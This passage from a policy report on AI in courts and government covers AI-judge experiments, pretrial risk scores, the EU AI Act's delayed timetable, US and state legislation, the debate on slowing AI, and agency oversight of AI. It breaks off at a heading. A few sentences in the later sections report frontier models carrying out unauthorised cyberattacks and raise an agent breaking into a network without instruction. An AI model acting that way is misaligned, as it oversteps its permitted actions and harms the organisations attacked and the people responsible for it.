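*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a different case, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The question was which state's law applied to a car accident with links to two states. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while 52% of the judges did, about the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

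The 52% is less damning than it sounds. With 61 judges, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The judges also had under an hour to work on an unfamiliar problem without their clerks. Some versions of the case used a flexible standard instead of a firm rule, which leaves more room to argue about the correct answer. There was no evidence in the accident case that sympathy swayed the judges, so the war-crimes result may not apply to other kinds of dispute.

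GPT-5's 100% score should also be read with care. Running one model many times on variations of one case is closer to asking one judge repeatedly than to asking 61 different judges. A model that understands the doctrine in that case will get it right every time, but it could misunderstand another doctrine and get that wrong every time. To estimate how well a model judges, researchers would need to test it on hundreds of different disputes, ideally with answers that experts agreed on before seeing the model's.

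Real cases also require much more than choosing between two outcomes. Someone has to find the relevant law, decide which witness to believe and write a judgment that the losing party can challenge. The researchers supplied agreed facts and a short list of authorities, so their test left out most of the work in which models make things up.

Michał Karp and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test of procurement law, but none passed the practical part, writing a judgment. They cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued poorly, even with access to a database of relevant texts. When the researchers asked models to mark the answers, the marks often differed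 from those of the official examiners, so using AI to check an AI judge's decisions might not be much of a safeguard.

GPT-5 is stronger than the models that took the Polish exam, and newer models may well pass it. Even apart from that difference, the results are compatible, because models seem to be good at applying a stated rule to stated facts and less reliable when they have to find the relevant law and work out the reasoning themselves.

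### Risk scores and release before trial

Courts have much longer experience with simpler algorithms that advise judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In many American courts, the judge sees a score, based on the defendant's age and record, that estimates how likely he is to miss court or be arrested again.

The potential benefit looks large. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several years of New York City arrests. They estimated that if it chose whom to detain, crime by released defendants could fall by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could fall by up to 42% with no more crime. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers inferred this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges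 released.

Actual use has been disappointing. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that releases rose only slightly, missed court dates and new crimes also rose, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have made them worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

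These findings suggest that combining a score with a judge's own judgement won't necessarily give the benefits of both, because the judge may ignore the score when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. They don't refute the New York study, in which a more sophisticated algorithm made the decisions itself.

There is also a mathematical limit on how fair such a score can be. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had labelled 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white ones. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both were largely right. Suppose that p is the share of a group who are rearrested, v is the share of people labelled high risk who are rearrested, and s is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had labelled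 high risk. Then

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of the people a risk tool flags are later rearrested, and the tool flags 60% of those who are rearrested. If half of one group and 30% of the other are rearrested, the tool wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who are not rearrested, but 17% in the second. No programmer can remove that gap while keeping the other two rates equal across the groups, unless the tool makes no false alarms. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and it should probably not be the vendor. The rearrest rate also counts arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of one group raises its rate even if people in both groups commit crimes equally often.

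Defendants have had limited success in challenging these tools. Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his rights by considering a COMPAS score at sentencing, because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not let a score determine the sentence. Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, but not how much each one counted.

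### Would a more consistent judge be a better one?

The argument for AI judges starts with the inconsistency of human ones. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians who applied for asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another. Those judges probably saw fairly similar applicants, so the difference came mostly from which judge was assigned. The car-accident experiment also suggests inconsistency. If judges reach the correct answer 52% of the time, and their errors are independent, two of them will disagree about the same case about half the time. A single model could treat like cases alike, and people could predict what the law requires of them. It would also be much faster, which matters to someone who has waited three years for a hearing.

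This is a serious argument, and praising human wisdom doesn't refute it. But consistency alone has little value. Robodebt's averaging formula was perfectly consistent, and a model that rejected every asylum claim would be too. A judge also has to be right, and the experiments with the best results used cases in which the right answer was unusually clear.

Defenders of judicial discretion say that legislatures often leave the answer open on purpose. A statute may tell the court to act in "the best interests of the child" because no rule could cover every family. Judges also sometimes depart from a precedent that has become unjust, and a higher court may adopt the change. A model that always follows precedent would never do this. But the war-crimes experiment complicates the case for discretion, because the judges favoured the sympathetic defendant without saying so. Mercy can be debated and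 appealed when a judge explains it, but if she hides it behind a discussion of precedent, the next, less likeable defendant has no stated reason to appeal against.

Accountability is a stronger objection. The Fifth Circuit could criticise Wingate by name and give the case to someone else. If one model decided every such case in the country, a case could be reassigned only to another company's model or a person. An update could also change how the model interprets a tenancy law, perhaps without the developer knowing. Few people would accept a company being able to replace all of a country's judges overnight. A court could reduce the problem by keeping a fixed version and testing each new one on old cases before switching, but somebody would still have to answer for the choice of model.

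The right to be heard is harder to assess. It means that a party can present her case to someone who might change his mind because of it. A model will read all 300 pages she submits, which a judge with a full docket may not. It can also give reasons, but researchers can't yet reliably tell whether those reasons are the ones that produced its answer, which is evidently true of some judges as well. A new problem is that lawyers could test their briefs on a copy of the model. A wealthy company could run 10,000 versions of its brief through it and submit the one that wins most often, while its opponent submits the only version she could write. The experiments used fixed briefs, so they don't show how a model would hold up against this.

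The answer needn't be the same for every dispute. If two businesses agree in advance to let a model settle a $4,000 invoice, and either can ask for a person to rehear the case, a wrong decision does little harm and is easy to reverse. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, with a human arbitrator reviewing the award. But in cases about prison, deportation or child custody, the loser hasn't agreed to the arrangement, and an appeal may come too late to undo the harm.

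For those cases, a model would be more useful as a critic of the judge's draft. It could point out a precedent she had overlooked or two similar defendants she had treated differently. She would then have to decide whether the difference was justified, and could explain why in her ruling. Courts could first test this on closed cases by asking experienced judges how many of the comments would have improved the decision, without telling them which comments came from the model.

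## Can law-making keep up with AI, or should AI be slowed?

Judges could immediately punish lawyers for invented citations because lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. Where no such duty exists, a legislature has to create one. The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far, but most of its duties for high-risk systems will start almost seven years after the European Commission proposed them.

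### The AI Act's timetable

The later dates in this table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and, for 2030, from Orrick.

| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 52 |
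| August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | New start for sensitive purposes such as hiring, benefits and policing | 80 |
| August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products | 88 |
| August 2030 | Deadline for older systems that public authorities use | 112 |

ChatGPT appeared while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the AI Act. They were therefore able to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked, before they reached a deal in December 2023. The EU's slowness helped in this case, because if it had passed the Act within 18 months, the law would have been out of date a few weeks later.

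Agreeing on the Act took 40 months, and preparing to apply its main part will take another 40. The preparation is slow partly because the Act states its duties in general terms. For example, a provider of hiring software has to make human oversight possible, but an engineer can't tell from the Act what to build or test. European standards bodies were supposed to supply that detail, but they were late.

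The authorities were late too. The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices two days after the prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Its code of practice for general-purpose models was due that May and appeared in July, about three weeks before companies had to comply. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint supervisors, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum listed only eight that had notified a contact point, three of them provisionally.

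In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to postpone the high-risk duties. The EU published the final text on 24 July 2026, nine days before those duties were due to apply. Legislators can act quickly when they have to, although postponing a duty is easier than agreeing on one. The new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent applies from December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission's proposal.

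Critics blame lobbying as well as late standards. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. These figures can't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. But late standards explain only why the dates moved, not why the Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" and now have to support it.

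### Systems sold before the deadline

The postponement matters more because the high-risk duties aren't retroactive. If a company puts a hiring system on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the system has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that such a system could stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have an incentive to launch their riskiest products before the deadline, because those products carry the most duties.

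Rushing a product out only helps a company if it can then leave the product mostly unchanged. That is difficult when the product is built on a language model, because the vendor may want to replace the model every few months. A simple scoring model, like the one Dutch officials used for childcare benefits, can run unchanged for years. The rule may also discourage repairs, since a vendor that overhauls a biased system could take on duties it would have avoided by leaving the bias in place.

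Public authorities get a longer deadline instead of an exemption. Systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, however old they are. A welfare office could start using a new risk score in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk duties. Robodebt ran for only about half a year longer than that after its full launch. Claimants would still have some protection in the meantime from data protection law and the ordinary rules on benefits.

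### How far AI could move in 40 months

If METR's time horizon doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/d)

From August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, to December 2027, T is 40 months. A doubling time of four months, close to recent measurements, gives ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth. A doubling time of 207 days, close to the longer-run average, gives about six doublings, or about 60-fold growth. The 16-month postponement alone adds a factor of 16 at the faster rate and about five at the slower one. All of these figures assume that the trend continues through the part of the period still ahead.

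Neither 1,000 nor 60 measures the effect on society. When the horizon doubles, the number of people who lose a job or a benefit doesn't double. A better model makes no difference to a claimant if her welfare office still uses a spreadsheet. But a single improvement can matter more than several doublings, for instance if it lets a model break into a hospital's network without human help.

Lawmakers need to know which parts of a law depend on what AI models can do. A duty to keep records of hiring decisions makes as much sense for a model that can handle week-long tasks as for one limited to five-minute tasks. But a list of tests that developers must run before releasing a frontier model could be obsolete within a year.

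### Congress

The US Congress has passed very little on AI. One exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the draft covered subjects ranging from research funding to teacher training, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split most of it into 11 bills, which cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing.

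The House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs, but Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

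Bills that a committee approves may still never get a vote. In July 2024, a Senate committee approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support. Mondaq's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) gave them little chance of passing because the summer recess and an election left little time. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, note that several bipartisan bills from those years failed, including ones on high-risk systems and personal data. They partly blame Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, for holding nine AI forums behind closed doors in 2023, which left the public and the press with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away.

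Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but President Trump can still veto its bills. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they all voted for an AI bill that Trump opposed, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

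The Senate has reached majorities that large on some AI questions. In 2025, it voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. On 9 November 2026, it voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data centres' electricity costs, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes. It will probably be harder to find 67 senators for rules on the models themselves. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, which might persuade a few of his colleagues to support such rules.

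Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill that has to pass every year, as AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) points out. House leaders of both parties already support adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. A president is less likely to veto the whole defence budget over one provision, but members also get less time to debate a provision in a bill that large.

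Democrats also disagree about how to organise the work. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz said taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel because they wanted to protect their own jurisdiction. Schumer won re-election as leader on 1 December and hasn't said whether he wants a new committee.

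A new committee may save less time than its supporters hope. International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that Van Hollen's version would have left the existing committees' legislative responsibilities unchanged, so a broad bill might still have had to go through all eight House committees. His support for a fast track to the Senate floor for bipartisan bills that have cleared committee seems more useful. Those bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass, which is also enough to override a veto in the Senate.

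The biggest obstacle may be disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. In early December, lawmakers still had no common position, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

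### The states

Some states have acted much faster. In mid-May 2026, with two weeks left in the session, Democrats in the Illinois Senate introduced eight AI bills, including one on catastrophic risks from large models. Legislation on those risks had reached the governor by late June, and Illinois had a frontier safety law by September.

The Illinois senators were quick because they modelled their bills on laws in California and New York. They wanted to create a "de facto national standard", according to Shaw Local's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), and one of them estimated that the three states cover about 40% of the American AI market. Copying saves companies from following three different sets of rules, but any mistake in the original law then applies in all three states.

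Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 at the same point in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell more, from 39 to 29. Trump's executive order of December 2025, which threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding, may have discouraged some of them. By June, though, the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

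Other states have been as slow as Congress. In Ohio, eight AI bills were stuck in one House committee in November. Its chairman, Thad Claggett, said none was ready and he wanted laws that wouldn't need immediate revision, according to WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. One of the bills would let the state investigate developers whose chatbots encourage suicide. On that subject, passing a law with a few flaws and fixing it the next year may be better than having no law.

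### Does the law have to lag?

Much existing law already covers AI. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law whether or not he uses AI to do it. Even the original FRONTIER Act would leave states' general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws in place. The gaps are in cases that earlier lawmakers didn't anticipate. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network without being told to, it may be unclear whether the developer, the customer or neither is liable. Trahan and several senators want to settle this by statute, and Van Hollen wanted liability to cover models that a company uses only internally.

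Legislators can also write rules that stay useful for longer. The AI Act's list of high-risk purposes includes hiring and credit scoring, which will still be sensitive in 2040. Its test for systemic risk from general-purpose models is more likely to become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but developers may well learn to build an equally dangerous model with fewer.

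However, a rule with little technical detail leaves somebody else to fill it in. In the EU this was the job of the standards bodies, and the dates slipped largely because those bodies were late. A general rule can therefore stay up to date while nobody knows how to comply with it. Legislators could reduce this problem by funding the standards work before they pass the law, or by starting with duties that need no technical standard, such as telling people that software helped decide their case.

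Some of the delay is also useful, because it gives others time to respond to proposals that well-organised companies can answer quickly. According to Soares, one Commission consultation on AI policy had 11 or 12 participants, and all but one came from industry. A faster procedure could easily lead to more consultations like that one. But public debate can't explain why 11 bills that had cleared committee were still waiting for a floor vote.

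In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society has more time than the capability charts suggest. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from adopting it, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

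Use has grown since then. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, says over a billion people regularly use the company's products. He also says heavy users produce about seven times as much as occasional ones, so many people probably still use AI for very little, which fits the argument that adoption is wide but shallow.

The argument is weaker for governments. A factory owner has to rebuild the factory, but a minister can order one department to apply a program to everyone. Robodebt went from pilots to 20,000 letters a week in little more than a year. Adoption in dangerous fields is also slow partly because of the law, which may, for instance, require tests before a hospital can use a new device. If legislators dropped such requirements because adoption was slow, adoption would speed up.

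Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from harms that need few users, such as the unauthorised cyberattacks that AP reports frontier models have carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly respond by making society more resilient, for example with better cyber defences. They oppose drastic restrictions on development because these could do harm themselves and would rest on very uncertain forecasts. Resilience is worth building whichever forecast is right, but it takes time, and hospitals and town councils rarely upgrade their computers quickly.

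### The case for slowing AI

The gap between law and technology would also shrink if the technology changed more slowly. In the formula above, doubling d has the same effect as halving T. If the horizon doubled every eight months instead of four, it would grow 32-fold in 40 months, the same growth as in 20 months at the current pace if the EU had applied its law that quickly. A one-year halt would prevent three doublings, an eightfold increase.

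Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Outside evaluators will slow development only if someone is required to act on their findings.

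Others want to halt advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. In early December, Sanders said that AI should count as a national emergency. That week, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws.

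A better reason to slow down than giving Congress time to legislate is that some errors with very powerful models might be impossible to correct afterwards. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do. If that is right, a developer that waits until it can explain a model's behaviour improves safety even if legislators don't use the extra time.

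Trump rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as vital to the American economy and to competition with China. In November, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The point about China is serious, since a halt that only American companies observed would let Chinese ones catch up. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead, whether export controls on chips slow Chinese developers too, and whether China would accept a mutual limit. Such a limit would need a way to check compliance. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, plans a bill that would let American labs work with Chinese ones on shared tests and verification methods.

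Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, the broadcaster ETV Bharat reported. The delay shows that a company can stop when it finds a problem, but not that every company will, particularly if a rival is about to launch. If companies agreed to hold back products, they would face less competitive pressure, but they could also use the agreement to protect their profits, so a government would have to supervise it. The accord that Trump and the leading companies signed in September is voluntary and, according to AP, focuses on auditors. AP doesn't mention any limit on the speed of AI development.

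Slowing AI has some public support. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two subjects, and some of those voters may have been concerned about electricity bills rather than the pace of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. These could slow AI a little by limiting computing power, but they would slow hospital diagnostic software as much as dangerous models.

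A congressional pause would face the same filibuster and veto as any other AI law. It therefore can't make up for Congress being too slow to regulate, at least while Trump is president, unless a disaster changes many Republican minds. The Sanders–Casar bill has another weakness, because anyone who wanted the pause to last forever could block the new agency. But the bill would also give AI companies a strong reason to want that agency set up quickly.

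Slowing frontier AI development would do little to stop governments from wrongly cutting off people's benefits, because simple software has caused most of those errors. To prevent them, a government can slow its own adoption of such software without a new law or China's agreement. Amsterdam did this when it tested Smart Check on live welfare applications and then dropped it.

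## Who can check a government's own use of AI?

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because the alderman in charge took the pilot's results seriously, whereas Robodebt's managers went ahead despite warnings. When officials don't want to know about a problem, someone outside the programme has to find it and have the power to stop it. Checks before launch can catch problems before any claimant loses money, but they mostly rely on the agency to check itself.

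### Deciding whether to use AI

A minister or senior official usually decides whether to automate a task. That is the time to ask whether the law allows the office to make decisions this way, and whether a simpler method would do. Robodebt should have ended at that point, because testing could not have made its income averaging lawful.

The person who decides often wants the savings. American agencies also have orders to move quickly. White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), directed them to remove barriers to AI and name a chief AI officer to champion it. The same officer can waive the safeguards for risky uses.

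Staff cuts also give an agency more reason to automate and leave it fewer people to review the results. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment requires an agency to write down what could go wrong before it starts using a system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about each system and publish the results. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive covers simple rule-based software, so it would apply to a formula like Robodebt's.

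The department scores its own system and can get credit for safeguards it has only promised. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it can take 15% off its impact score. A system that scores 58% would be at the third level, which starts at 50%, but this deduction lowers its score to about 49%. That puts it at the second level, where no person has to make the final decision.

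The EU AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The body must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. It sends the results to a national supervisor but doesn't need the supervisor's approval. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

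M-25-21 requires American agencies to write an impact assessment for each high-impact system, comparing its expected benefit with their existing process, the same comparison that ended Smart Check. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system has to review the assessment, and a named official has to sign to accept the risk. But the public may never see the assessment. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an appeal by two campaign groups after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to release its assessments.

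### Contracts and dependence on vendors

An agency has the most influence over a vendor just before it signs the contract, when it can insist on access for auditors, complete logs, notice before the model changes, and a way to take its data elsewhere. M-25-21 only advises agencies to consider terms that prevent lock-in. If an agency can't access the model directly, the memorandum lets it test the system by submitting questions and checking the answers. Such tests can reveal a high error rate, but they won't show whether next month's version will behave the same way.

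A dispute in 2026 showed how suddenly a government can lose an AI supplier. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* adds that the government can still choose another supplier, as long as it follows the law.

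Whichever side one takes, a benefits office that relied on a single model would have had to replace it at short notice, with little time to test the replacement. The government's lawyers also told the court that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If that is true, it is equally true of the models the Pentagon kept.

Prices create another kind of dependence. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, expects federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory discounts end. An office that has already laid off its caseworkers will find it hard to refuse a higher price.

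The FBI tries to avoid this by building systems that work with any vendor's model. That helps with prices and sudden bans, but switching models may change the outcome of some cases, so each switch requires new tests.

### What a public register shows

Congress requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The Justice Department's is a good test because the department prosecutes and imprisons people. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports 315 uses in the 2025 inventory, up from four two years earlier. The department labelled 114 of them high-impact, which under M-25-21 means their output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

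A reader can learn a fair amount from it. The Bureau of Prisons uses software to predict which new inmates will misbehave, and sets their security level accordingly. Another tool, PATTERN, estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Marshals Service uses Clearview AI's facial recognition, and says investigators must corroborate any match before acting on it. An inmate's lawyer who reads these entries at least knows which documents to ask for.

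She won't learn how well the software works, because even a complete entry mostly records that an agency has tested a system, not how often the system was wrong. Many entries are also incomplete. The Marshals Service is considering Amazon's facial recognition software for its prisoner records, and the department left every risk management field for that use blank. The Civil Division listed 17 uses and named a vendor for only one.

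She also can't tell what is missing. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI listed 50 uses of AI in January, but its chief AI officer later said it had approved 139. The FBI says the others will appear in the next annual edition of the list. A person affected by one of those systems may have to wait most of a year to find out that it exists.

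The label "high-impact" is hard to compare across agencies. Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The Justice Department accounts for about 9% of all the uses and 26% of the high-impact ones. It labels 36% of its uses high-impact, while the other agencies together label 10%. Much of the difference is probably because its work is unusually risky, but it may also apply the label more readily than other agencies.

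### The agency's own controls

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses: testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a chance to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch the system off. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance.

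| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrew or retired four others |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had stopped any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but hadn't finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
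| Energy | Relabelled two uses as not high-impact |
| EPA | Relabelled one use and hadn't met all the requirements for another |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, Health | Hadn't published an update |

The deadline had some effect, since several agencies withdrew systems. But the FBI's January entries listed none of the required practices as complete for its nine deployed high-impact uses. Because the Justice Department missed the deadline and published no update, outsiders couldn't tell whether the FBI had since done the work, switched the systems off or kept using them anyway. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested system can't sue to enforce it.

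Relabelling may be proper. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, which staff can use for ordinary office work. But whether an AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision depends on what officials do with it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains how the government's personnel office applies the test to software that summarises job applications. The use is high-impact if an official just approves the software's output, but generally not if she independently reviews the application and decides on that basis.

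The distinction is sensible in principle, but it lets an agency avoid the safeguards by promising careful human review, without having to show that the review works.

M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. The EU AI Act probably would not have covered it either.

### Auditors and ombudsmen

Auditors can demand records and interview staff, so they can find out what a register leaves blank. The inspector general for the American tax authority, the IRS, examined five deployed high-impact systems that help choose which cases IRS staff work on. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality tests. All five drew on a data warehouse that, according to its own web page, users should not rely on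 in place of the original records for operational decisions.

The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after M-25-21's deadline for agencies to comply or stop. Inspectors general can recommend changes and embarrass an agency, but they can't order it to shut down a system. They can also cover only a small part of what agencies do. This audit examined five of the IRS's 225 AI uses.

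An audit can still catch a classification that nobody else would question. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has now called for better classification and a board to govern AI.

The other limit is that overseers aren't fully independent. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later found that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them.

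Ombudsmen start from complaints, so they can notice harm that an agency's own tests missed. But they depend on people complaining and on officials telling them the truth. The Australian Ombudsman's report on Robodebt suffered because officials didn't. Ombudsmen are also getting busier. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

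### Parliament

A parliament can change the law, refuse funding and make a minister answer questions in public. It can also make safeguards last by putting them in statute. The American inventories are required by statute, whereas the next administration can replace M-25-21, a memorandum that itself replaced President Biden's. From January 2027, the Democrats who will chair congressional committees can subpoena agencies' impact assessments without needing Trump's signature.

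Legislators mainly lack the time to check the government's use of AI, and sometimes the motive. A member who sits on three committees is unlikely to read 114 inventory entries. Where the government needs a majority in parliament, that majority has little wish to embarrass its own ministers.

### Australia's reforms

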